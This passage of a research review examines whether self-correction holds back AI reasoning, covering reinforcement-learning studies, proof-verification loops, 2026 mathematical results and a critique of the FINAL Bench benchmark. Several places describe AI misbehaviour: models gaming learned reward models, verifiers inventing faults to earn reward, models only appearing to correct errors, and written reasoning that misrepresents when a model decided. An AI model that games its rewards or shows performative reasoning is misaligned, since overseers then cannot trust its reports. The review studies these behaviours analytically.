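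Correction contributed more in programming. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, SCoRe lowered Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-answer accuracy from 53.7% to 52.4% but raised its accuracy after review from 56.7% to 64.6%. Revision also helped in the fairer comparison that Huang and colleagues had called for. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, taking the most common answer added 7.4 percentage points if all the solutions were independent and 10.5 points if half were revisions. These 2024 results were the first clearly positive ones for intrinsic self-correction, but developers soon got much larger gains from a simpler reward.

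### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model worked examples.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded each one for a right final answer and, with equal weight, for putting its working and answer in the required places. Nothing in the reward depended on the quality of the working. The training method then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

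advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 solutions follow the format and four are right. The average reward for correctness is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If right solutions contain more checking than wrong ones, checking becomes more common, and so does anything else that right solutions tend to share.

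The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted this as the model learning to reflect on its own. They highlighted an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version, partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

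These observations are weaker evidence that the model learned to correct itself than the accuracy figures are that it became more skilled. The word list also included "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with errors. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the word may have become common because the model had more room to use it. In the published "aha" example, the model starts over by squaring both sides of the equation, as it did the first time, and the example stops before the final answer.

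### Where the habit comes from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful solutions. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

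Before the training, Qwen already showed four habits more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning failing approaches, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on example solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. With examples of the same length filled with placeholder text, Llama stayed at around 30% to 35%, so longer answers did not explain the improvement. Examples with these habits but wrong final answers worked as well as examples with right answers. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking results and abandoning failing approaches, and weakened the other two.

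This is the best evidence that a lack of self-correction can limit a model's performance. The researchers added the habits, kept the later training the same, and roughly doubled the final score. But the models were small, and Countdown suits trial and error unusually well because simple arithmetic is enough to check each attempt.

Many later models would not need this help, since their base versions already reflect to some extent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions and found that some of its solutions already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its solutions with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found reflection in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model, though far less than in a version trained on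 DeepSeek-R1's output.

*Inherited, Not Invented* traced the word "wait" through the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage. The word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, when the developers added solutions written by reasoning models. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate to about 12.7.

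Eighteen reinforcement-learning runs started from base models that did not write "wait", and they raised accuracy on a mathematics test by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the runs, the model still almost never wrote "wait" after training, and phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place. In another experiment, the researchers taught a small model to write "Wait" often and then trained it to give right answers. The model stopped using the word completely, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

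A model can still correct errors without saying so. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early on, but later it tried one solution after another until one worked. The 17 runs therefore show that large gains don't require explicit corrections, but they don't rule out corrections that the model leaves unstated.

### How much reflection changes

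Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how reflection affects a model's answers. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark every point where a solution stated a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

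Kang and colleagues also split the gains from training into better first answers and better use of reflection.

| Training compared | Gain in first answers, in points | Gain from reflection, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after reinforcement learning, 7B model | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Before and after reinforcement learning, 32B model | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Imitating solutions cut at the first stated answer or at the sixth | 3.75 | 0.3 |

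Training on solutions with more reflection thus worked better, but mainly because it improved the model's first answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that these solutions expose the model to several ways of solving a problem. When they raised the share of training solutions in which reflection corrected a mistake from none to all, the trained models became no better at turning a wrong answer into a right one.

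The small contribution from reflection depends partly on where the study drew the line between the first try and reflection. If a model working on the pencil problem corrects 7 × 24 before it gives a total, its first answer is right and the correction counts as part of the first try. The study shows that checking a finished answer does little for these models, but it doesn't show how much correction went into reaching that answer. *FoE* (2026) suggests that correction works better before the first answer is finished. It found that reasoning models reflected less often, less completely and less deeply after their first solution. When the researchers inserted prompts pointing to an error, models were also less likely to correct it in later solutions, and more often refused to or only appeared to.

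Even late reflection matters more than the 2% figure implies, because most first answers are already right and leave nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues tested a program that stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so reflection had removed about a fifth of the errors. On the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of errors. Some of the loss may come from the program stopping the model too soon. Still, a three-point difference at this level could matter a great deal in a long task.

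Two other studies disagree about whether a model that changes course is correcting itself or just struggling. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million solutions, mostly from small models, and found changes of strategy in about 6% of them. On mathematics problems, one model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed strategy and 32.7% when it did not. Much of this gap arose because the model changed strategy more often on hard problems, and it shrank from 18 points to 8 when the researchers compared solutions to the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing strategy did harm, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly.

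In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict, at each point in the working, which option the model would finally choose. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost at once, although the model kept writing as if it were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable only gradually. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes' predictions shifted sharply, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. But the results were inconsistent on whether the shifts coincided with these expressions in the text, which makes the text a poor guide to where a correction takes place.

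A model can correct an error without showing the correction in its written reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of four open models. On school mathematics problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 42.7% of cases on these problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

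As in Tsui's experiments, the models did far worse with natural errors. When Qwen3-4B's own reasoning on the school problems led to a wrong result, its final answer was almost always wrong too. This is partly a selection effect, because the model has already failed to catch any mistakes that remain at the end of its reasoning.

Reasoning models seem to correct errors in situations where ordinary models rarely do. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from those that begin with doubt alone. Corrections of the second kind were largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. However, the researchers counted only solutions that went wrong, changed course and ended with the right answer, so the figures exclude cases in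 which doubt led a model away from a right answer.

### By-product or separate barrier

Self-correction need not be a separate barrier to general intelligence if models learn it when developers train them to give right answers. But if most reflection changes nothing, the large gains of reasoning models must have come mainly from something else. Both can be partly true, because a model may learn to check its steps before it answers and gain little from checking again afterwards.

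For mathematics and puzzles, the evidence fairly strongly favours the view that self-correction is a by-product of training. DeepSeek did not reward checking, yet signs of checking increased. The habit often came from training data, and it grew or shrank as developers trained the model for right answers. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model did hit a barrier, but a set of example solutions was enough to remove it. For open models, the evidence that late reflection adds little is also fairly strong. The evidence is much weaker for correction during the first attempt, because no experiment has separated steps that were right from the start from steps that the model silently corrected.

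Training models directly to correct themselves may still help. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) rewarded models for the quality of their reflection and reported better accuracy and self-correction, although models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little. This is a reason to keep working on correction, but it does not show that better correction would raise overall performance more than better knowledge or reasoning would.

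The evidence is less informative about today's leading systems. DeepSeek-R1 was near the frontier in early 2025, but most of the controlled training experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model, but its strong results on review do not show which part of its training made them possible.

The by-product reading also depends on answers that a program can mark. DeepSeek used fixed rules to mark answers in mathematics, coding and logic. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model can learn to score well on them without doing the task better. A business plan or a historical argument has no answer key, so this kind of training cannot reward good checking in the same way on such tasks.

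## Correction that relies on outside checks

An answer key can only mark questions that someone has already solved. New problems need another kind of check. Some supply one because, as with the SAT puzzles that Stav and colleagues used, a solution is much easier to check than to find. Take this small SAT formula:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄)

Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ and x₄ to false satisfies the formula, as one pass through the three brackets confirms. A formula with 100 variables and 400 such brackets has about 10³⁰ possible settings. A good algorithm does not try them all, but its search can still take very long. Checking a proposed setting takes at most 1,200 look-ups, but nobody knows an equally quick way to check a claim that a formula has no solution.

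The generation-verification gap is the margin by which a system is better at judging answers than at producing them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no such gap when models wrote proofs in ordinary language. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. So a model can be bad at checking answers even when they are easy to check in principle.

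On some tasks, such as recalling the date of a treaty or recommending a film, checking an answer is about as hard as giving one, for people as well as AI systems, because both take much the same knowledge. The real test of a business strategy or a research proposal is how it turns out, which may take years to learn.

### How a generate, verify and revise loop works

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop for solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a high-school contest with six problems that require full proofs. A single model performs every step, without web search, code or other tools.

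The model first writes a proof and a summary stating whether the solution is complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens at this stage, and the drafts were generally poor. The model is then prompted again to review and improve the draft, with a new token allowance.

The proof then goes to the verifier, which is the same model prompted to list faults but not repair them. The verifier quotes each faulty passage and labels it either a critical error, which breaks the logic, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the argument is incomplete. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the list. The model then revises the proof, and where it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The new version goes back to the verifier.

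The loop accepts a proof that passes five checks. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. If the verifier's mistakes are independent from one check to the next, a flaw it misses 30% of the time has about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of surviving all five. But a verifier that wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. And if the model overlooks a flaw for the same reason every time, five checks are no better than one. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier rarely missed critical errors and sometimes objected to trivial steps, but they did not measure either rate.

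The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In a separate evaluation, where each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the best, the models scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The same evaluators ran the loop with Gemini on a contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. Neither comparison equalised computation. Huang and Yang also ran the whole loop repeatedly to obtain solutions, so part of the gain may come from extra attempts.

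All three models failed on Problem 6, which is to find the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid under certain conditions. Gemini found an easy upper limit of 4,048, then used a false claim about where tiles can lie to try to prove that no smaller number would work. A verifier can reject such an argument, but the model still has to produce a better one.

### Three sources of the check

Huang and Yang's loop is still intrinsic self-correction, because the same model gives the verdicts, though in a different context. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proving system, Rethlas, that keeps the writer's whole history of attempts but starts each check afresh, with only the proof and its references. Liu explains that "authors believe their own proofs, and so do models". Another proof system, described in *QED* (2026), separates writing from checking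 because a shared context had led to circular reasoning.

Shao and colleagues saw the same leniency in their model. When it wrote a proof and judged it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. To train that verifier, they had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded the verifier for matching the scores. But the verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. When they added the second model's verdicts to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

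The verifier then supplied the reward for training the proof writer, which also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails receives a reward of 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is sound, it receives nothing. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. This scheme directly rewards noticing errors, unlike the reward for final answers used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

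After training, one model could write and check proofs. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and had the model check each one 64 times. In each round, they kept the 64 best proofs, chose eight of the check reports on each, preferring those that listed faults, and had the model write one revision per report. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. With this search, the model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

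Liu reports a more direct comparison of checking methods, using OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, a model chosen because it was weak at the task. In the OSVerify system, one agent flags possible errors and another decides whether each is real. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research lemmas |
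|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On two of the three sets, a single judgement could not reject any invalid proofs without exceeding the 5% limit. Splitting the work helped on all three, and OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens. Training the second agent helped a lot on the Putnam problems but not on Hard2Verify.

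A lenient verifier does the most harm when sound proofs are rare. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are sound, and the verifier accepts all 20 and 5% of the rest. It accepts 69 proofs, and 49 of them are wrong. The verifier in *QED* did better. It accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. Seventeen verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of, say, 10% among accepted proofs, and they don't show how many sound proofs the verifier rejected.

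Errors in accepted results spread when later work builds on them. In Danus, a system Liu helped develop, several agents add proved statements to a shared store. One of its proofs relied on 499 of these statements. If each had an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 499 were true would be less than 1%, by the formula LeCun applied to tokens. Danus can withdraw a false statement and everything that depends on it, but only if something exposes the error.

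Google DeepMind's Aletheia combines a model's judgement with outside information. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as having a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia also searches the web to confirm theorems and uses computational tools to check complex expressions. In a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it solved four open ones without human help. It also attempted ten lemmas that mathematicians had taken from their unpublished research, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its proofs.

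Only formal software such as Lean gives a check that does not depend on a model's judgement. Someone has to write the theorem and proof in Lean's language, and a small program then confirms that every step follows. The program does not check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem meant to state that primes are odd. Lean accepts the theorem, but as written it covers only primes equal to 4. Since no prime equals 4, the theorem is true but establishes nothing about any actual prime.

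### Refinement loops in the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a contest on grid puzzles in which a solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. The examples provide a partial check on any program that the solver proposes. The solver can reject a program that gets any example wrong, but a program that gets them all right may still fail on the test grid.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the "refinement loop" as the main theme of that year's contest. In such a loop, a system generates many candidate programs, tests them on a puzzle's examples, and uses the results to improve them. The company Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54% without changing the model. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. According to Poetiq, the loop made Claude Opus 4.5 about as accurate, at about $60 a puzzle.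 Opus 4.5 alone had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025).

A loop that costs 38 times as much as a single run should beat it. A fairer test would spend the same $31 on independent attempts and use the examples to choose among them. Much of the gain might come from selection rather than revision. Chollet and colleagues also point out that the loops they had seen were domain-specific, and that the underlying model still needed enough knowledge of the domain.

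### Finding and confirming the mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems at a rate that would have seemed implausible in 2025. The developers' own accounts indicate how much checking helped to find these results rather than only confirm them.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". Outside mathematicians checked the proof afterwards. For ten more results in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits its system with the arguments, which staff helped write up and formalize in Lean. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but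 did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success.

Checking played a clearer part in a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of prime numbers. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model raised the share proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. After its first 650 ideas failed, the model coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried other ideas without success, 13 checked arguments and two helped to write the paper. The copies ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

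This checking happened during the search, and the numerical tests were an outside check. After Claude had the result, it had other copies of itself look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the proof, while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. Anthropic did not repeat the search without the 13 checkers, so nobody knows whether they were necessary.

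The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned the type of formula at the start of this section, with three variables in each bracket. It held that any algorithm for deciding whether such a formula has a solution must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a faster algorithm, which refuted the hypothesis and so narrowed the known gap between solving these formulas and checking a solution. Its running time is

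2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where n is the number of variables. The exponent grows more slowly than n, though the time still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. On this account, the Lean proof confirmed an algorithm the model had already found. The statement does not describe how the model tested its ideas along the way, and the model could have corrected itself many times within 14 million tokens.

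AI models also did much of the checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances reviewed it, and models compared it with the printed version. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Lean verifies the steps of both proofs, but human or AI readers have to check that each formal theorem matches its paper.

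Other releases came out before anyone had finished checking them. Liu recounts that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October, from about 4,000 attempted problems, with about half still unverified. Within days it withdrew three for a sign error and revised 14. OSVerify later found that each of 11 OpenAI preprints contained a significant mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. By contrast, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, which made it too long for any person to check by reading.

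In these cases, formal checking mainly confirmed results. Less formal checking took place during the zeta-function search and may have taken place during the others. The 722 manuscripts show that a model can find results faster than its developer can verify them. Checking therefore limits what people can trust, even where it does not limit what the model discovers.

### Did checks remove a constraint, or supply better training?

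AI has advanced fastest where answers are easy to check. One explanation is that poor self-correction was holding models back and outside checks made up for it. Another is that checkable fields provide rewards for training, which made models better at producing correct answers on the first try. Chollet and colleagues hold that AI can reliably automate a task if the model has enough relevant knowledge and the task gives verifiable feedback. Both explanations predict this, because the same feedback can guide a search or train a model.

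The loops of Huang and Yang and of Poetiq support the first explanation. Neither changed the model, so better training cannot explain their gains, though extra computation might. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports the second, because its verifier supplied the training reward. On 91 contest-style problems, the trained model wrote better proofs in a single attempt than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although DeepSeek's own verifier judged the proofs. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) cites an earlier example, AlphaProof, which combined reinforcement learning with Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO.

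The problems that remain unsolved also suggest that correction is no longer the main constraint, since if it were, these systems would fail mostly by accepting wrong proofs. When DeepSeek's model could not solve a problem, it had typically identified the real faults in its own attempts. Liu describes a similar case in the theory of matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in algebra. Three runs of Rethlas produced proofs that its verifier rejected. Danus, which used the same kind of verifier but ran seven agents for about five days, solved the problem. The checks worked in both systems, but Rethlas did not find a correct proof.

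This evidence suggests that finding the right idea is the harder part of research mathematics once a good check exists. It does not show what made recent models better at finding ideas. Training with checkable rewards may also have taught them to correct themselves silently as they work, in which case each explanation is partly right.

An experiment could separate the effects of the training and the outside check by varying them independently. Developers would train two copies of a model, giving only one of them rewards from a certain field, and then test both copies in that field with and without a check, using equal computation.

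| Change | Prediction if missing checks were the constraint | Prediction if training rewards drove progress |
|---|---|---|
| Give a check to the copy trained without the rewards | Large gain | Small gain |
| Take the check away from the copy trained with them | Large loss | Small loss |

The experiment would also need a condition that runs the loop for the same number of rounds but uses verifier reports from unrelated proofs. If scores rose as much with these irrelevant reports, the benefit would come from repeated attempts rather than from correction. A field with a newly built simulator would suit the test best, because existing models could not have trained on its results.

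## What FINAL Bench measured, and whether its conclusion follows

In FINAL Bench, a model writes an answer, looks for its own errors and revises without any outside check. Other language models then score the result. The benchmark has 100 open-ended tasks in 15 domains, including medicine, ethics, economics and war. Each task contains a hidden trap, a tempting but faulty line of reasoning based on a known human bias, such as relying too heavily on the first number one sees.

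One task is set in Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many numbered rooms, all occupied. An uncountably infinite crowd arrives, and the manager claims, "By applying Cantor's diagonal argument, I can accommodate them all." The hotel could take in a countable crowd, one that fits on a numbered list, by moving each guest to the room with twice their current room number and giving the newcomers the odd-numbered rooms. But Cantor's argument is the classic proof that no numbered list can hold an uncountable crowd, so it shows that the manager's claim is false. The model must prove or disprove the claim, give its confidence in each step, and openly backtrack if it finds an error.

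Kim and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, under two conditions. In the baseline condition, each model answered in a single call. In the MetaCog condition, a scaffold had the model write an answer, review it for errors, biases and hidden assumptions, and then revise it.

Three of the tested models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) also served as judges. They scored each response on five axes from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. The judges' prompt included the hidden trap and a description of the ideal response. The overall score is a weighted sum of the five axis scores, out of 100.

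### Where the 14 points came from

The scaffold raised the average overall score from 61.12 to 75.17, a gain of 14.05 points. The table shows how much each axis contributed to that gain. Some of the changes were calculated from the published point totals.

| Axis | Weight | Baseline mean | Change with scaffold | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process Quality (structured reasoning) | 15 | 0.745 | under +0.01 | under 0.15 |
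| Metacognitive Accuracy (stating confidence and limits) | 20 | 0.694 | +0.035 | +0.71 |
| Error Recovery (detecting and correcting errors) | 25 | 0.302 | +0.533 | +13.32 |
| Integration Depth (combining perspectives) | 20 | 0.729 | −0.010 | −0.20 |
| Final Correctness | 20 | 0.695 | under +0.01 | under 0.15 |

Error Recovery accounted for 94.8% of the gain, and SeaWolf-AI bases its conclusion about AGI directly on this figure. The weights make little difference, since Error Recovery would still account for about 93% if all five axes counted equally.

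Final Correctness accounted for less than 1% of the gain, or at most 0.14 points. On its scale from 0 to 1, it rose by no more than 0.007, which is equivalent to one answer in 36 moving up one step of 0.25. With the scaffold, responses showed far more correction but were, on average, about as correct as before.

That average may hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 20.1 points, of which 5.1 came from axes other than Error Recovery, so its answers may have become more correct. Kimi K2.5 lost 1.6 points on those axes. An average could also stay unchanged because the revisions fixed some answers and spoiled others, so the break-even rule needs separate counts of each.

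The FINAL Bench leaderboard text concludes that teaching models to correct their errors is the path to AGI-level reasoning, because "Everything else is already there." The benchmark's scores contradict this. With the scaffold, the models fell 24.8 points short of a perfect score. Error Recovery accounted for only 4.1 of those points, while Final Correctness accounted for about 6, more than any other axis.

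### Nothing to recover from

FINAL Bench describes the ideal response to its Hilbert's Hotel task as one that begins with "initial intuitive acceptance" of the manager's claim and then disproves and corrects it. A model that knows the mathematics would reject the claim immediately, so its answer would be right but would contain no correction. It could match the description only by first accepting the claim or pretending to.

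A medical task has the same problem. A patient takes three drugs, and the trap is to treat all three interactions as equally dangerous. According to the task's notes, models that correct this overstatement score higher on Error Recovery, but a model that ranks the dangers properly from the start has nothing to correct.

Other tasks require revisions that do not correct the model's own errors. In one, a patient receives an antibiotic, and tests two days later show that the bacteria resist it. The model has to write a treatment plan for each stage and revise the earlier ones, but the prompt describes every stage from the start, including the test results that show the first drug will fail. The model can still show how a doctor should respond to new evidence, but it does not have to notice its own mistake.

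A low Error Recovery score can therefore mean that a model made an error and missed it, or that it never made one. In the baseline condition, 79.6% of responses scored 0.25, the lowest score any response received. Final Correctness averaged 0.695, so many of these responses were probably at least partly right.

Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks, and the judges score Error Recovery at 0.75 when a response visibly repairs an error and 0.25 when it doesn't.

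| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traps avoided from the start | 90 | 40 |
| Errors repaired | 5 | 50 |
| Errors left in place | 5 | 10 |
| Right answers at the end | 95 | 90 |
| Error Recovery score | 0.275 | 0.50 |

Model A gives more right answers, but model B scores 5.6 points higher on Error Recovery. If each right answer earns full marks for Final Correctness and each wrong one earns nothing, model A's extra right answers make up only one of those points.

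Counting recoveries only among answers that were initially wrong would remove this problem. By this measure, model A repaired 50% of its errors and model B repaired 83%, and a reader could see separately that model B had made six times as many errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used this method to test whether models would reconsider careless claims about cause and effect. Each model answered 60 practical questions, and between 49 and 56 of its first answers failed. The researchers then asked it to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships and counted how many of the failed answers now passed. A full account would also include right answers that became wrong after revision. Stav and colleagues reported these, but FINAL Bench does not score them as a separate axis.

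### Asking for the behaviour that earns the score

The MetaCog prompts tell a model to look for errors and write a corrected revision. Error Recovery rewards visible detection and correction, so a model that follows the instructions can raise its score even if its first answer had no important errors.

With the scaffold, 98.1% of responses scored at least 0.75 for Error Recovery, but Final Correctness barely changed. It should have risen sharply if most of these responses had revised a wrong conclusion into a right one. The revisions must mostly have changed points that did not affect the conclusion, added remarks about correction, or done about as much harm as good. Some may still have been useful, since a response can remove a false supporting claim without changing its final answer.

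Stav and colleagues tested revision in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns, but its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A judge who looked only for signs of revision might still have rated these responses highly.

A different scaffold could probably produce a different "bottleneck". If the prompts had asked models to compare more perspectives, Integration Depth might have risen the most, but that would not show that combining perspectives is what holds AI back.

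### What a placebo would look like

Kim and colleagues compare their two conditions to a placebo-controlled clinical trial, in which the placebo lacks only the active ingredient. The FINAL Bench baseline is closer to no treatment, because the model gets one call instead of three, less room to write and no second look at its answer. Any of these differences could affect the score, even if the model never searched for errors.

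*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) describes a closer comparison between a system that drafts, criticises and revises an answer and a version that skips the criticism. This separates the effect of criticism from that of another pass. The same comparison on FINAL Bench would show whether asking models to find errors helps more than just asking them to rewrite.

The methods being compared also need equal computation, as Huang and colleagues showed when they compared debate with voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, where voting among independent answers beat two well-known self-correction methods with equal computation. This comparison would be harder to run on FINAL Bench, because essays on gene editing or climate policy have no single short answer to vote on.

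*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) included a placebo condition. Small coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had four attempts at each of 40 difficult cases. In one condition, the prompt included information from earlier errors. In the placebo condition, the prompt had the same form but contained no useful information about the error. The models passed the visible tests in 10 cases with the real information and 12 with the placebo. İşcan warns that this does not prove the two are equally good, and much larger models may make better use of the details. But without the placebo condition, readers could easily have credited the 10 successes to learning from errors.

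A fairer version of FINAL Bench would give both groups three calls and similar amounts of text. The control group's review prompt could ask the model to make its writing clearer instead of looking for errors. Judges would then assess the final conclusions with all remarks about self-correction removed, without knowing which group each came from.

### Judges that may like the look of reflection

Using tested models as judges risks favouritism. The baseline ranking shows no sign of it, with Gemini 3 Pro eighth and Claude Opus 4.6 last. A preference that all three judges share would be harder to spot and would affect the comparison between conditions more than the ranking of models.

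One such preference might be for text that sounds thoughtful. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) inserted phrases such as "wait, let me think about it" between the options that reasoning models had to judge, which made the models significantly more likely to choose the later option. Responses written with the MetaCog scaffold probably contain many such phrases. This evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues tested older models that chose between options rather than scoring responses on several axes.

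Kim and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human scores on 20 tasks and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so 0.87 is strong. This suggests that people using the same scoring guide would reach similar results. But if the guide gives points for visible correction whether or not there was an error, people who follow it will give those points too.

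### Thirty tasks and the difficulty effect

The FINAL Bench leaderboard reports 1,800 evaluations, from 100 tasks, nine models and two conditions. But one of its captions reads "9 Models × 30 Tasks", and the chart of task difficulty shows "30 evaluated tasks".
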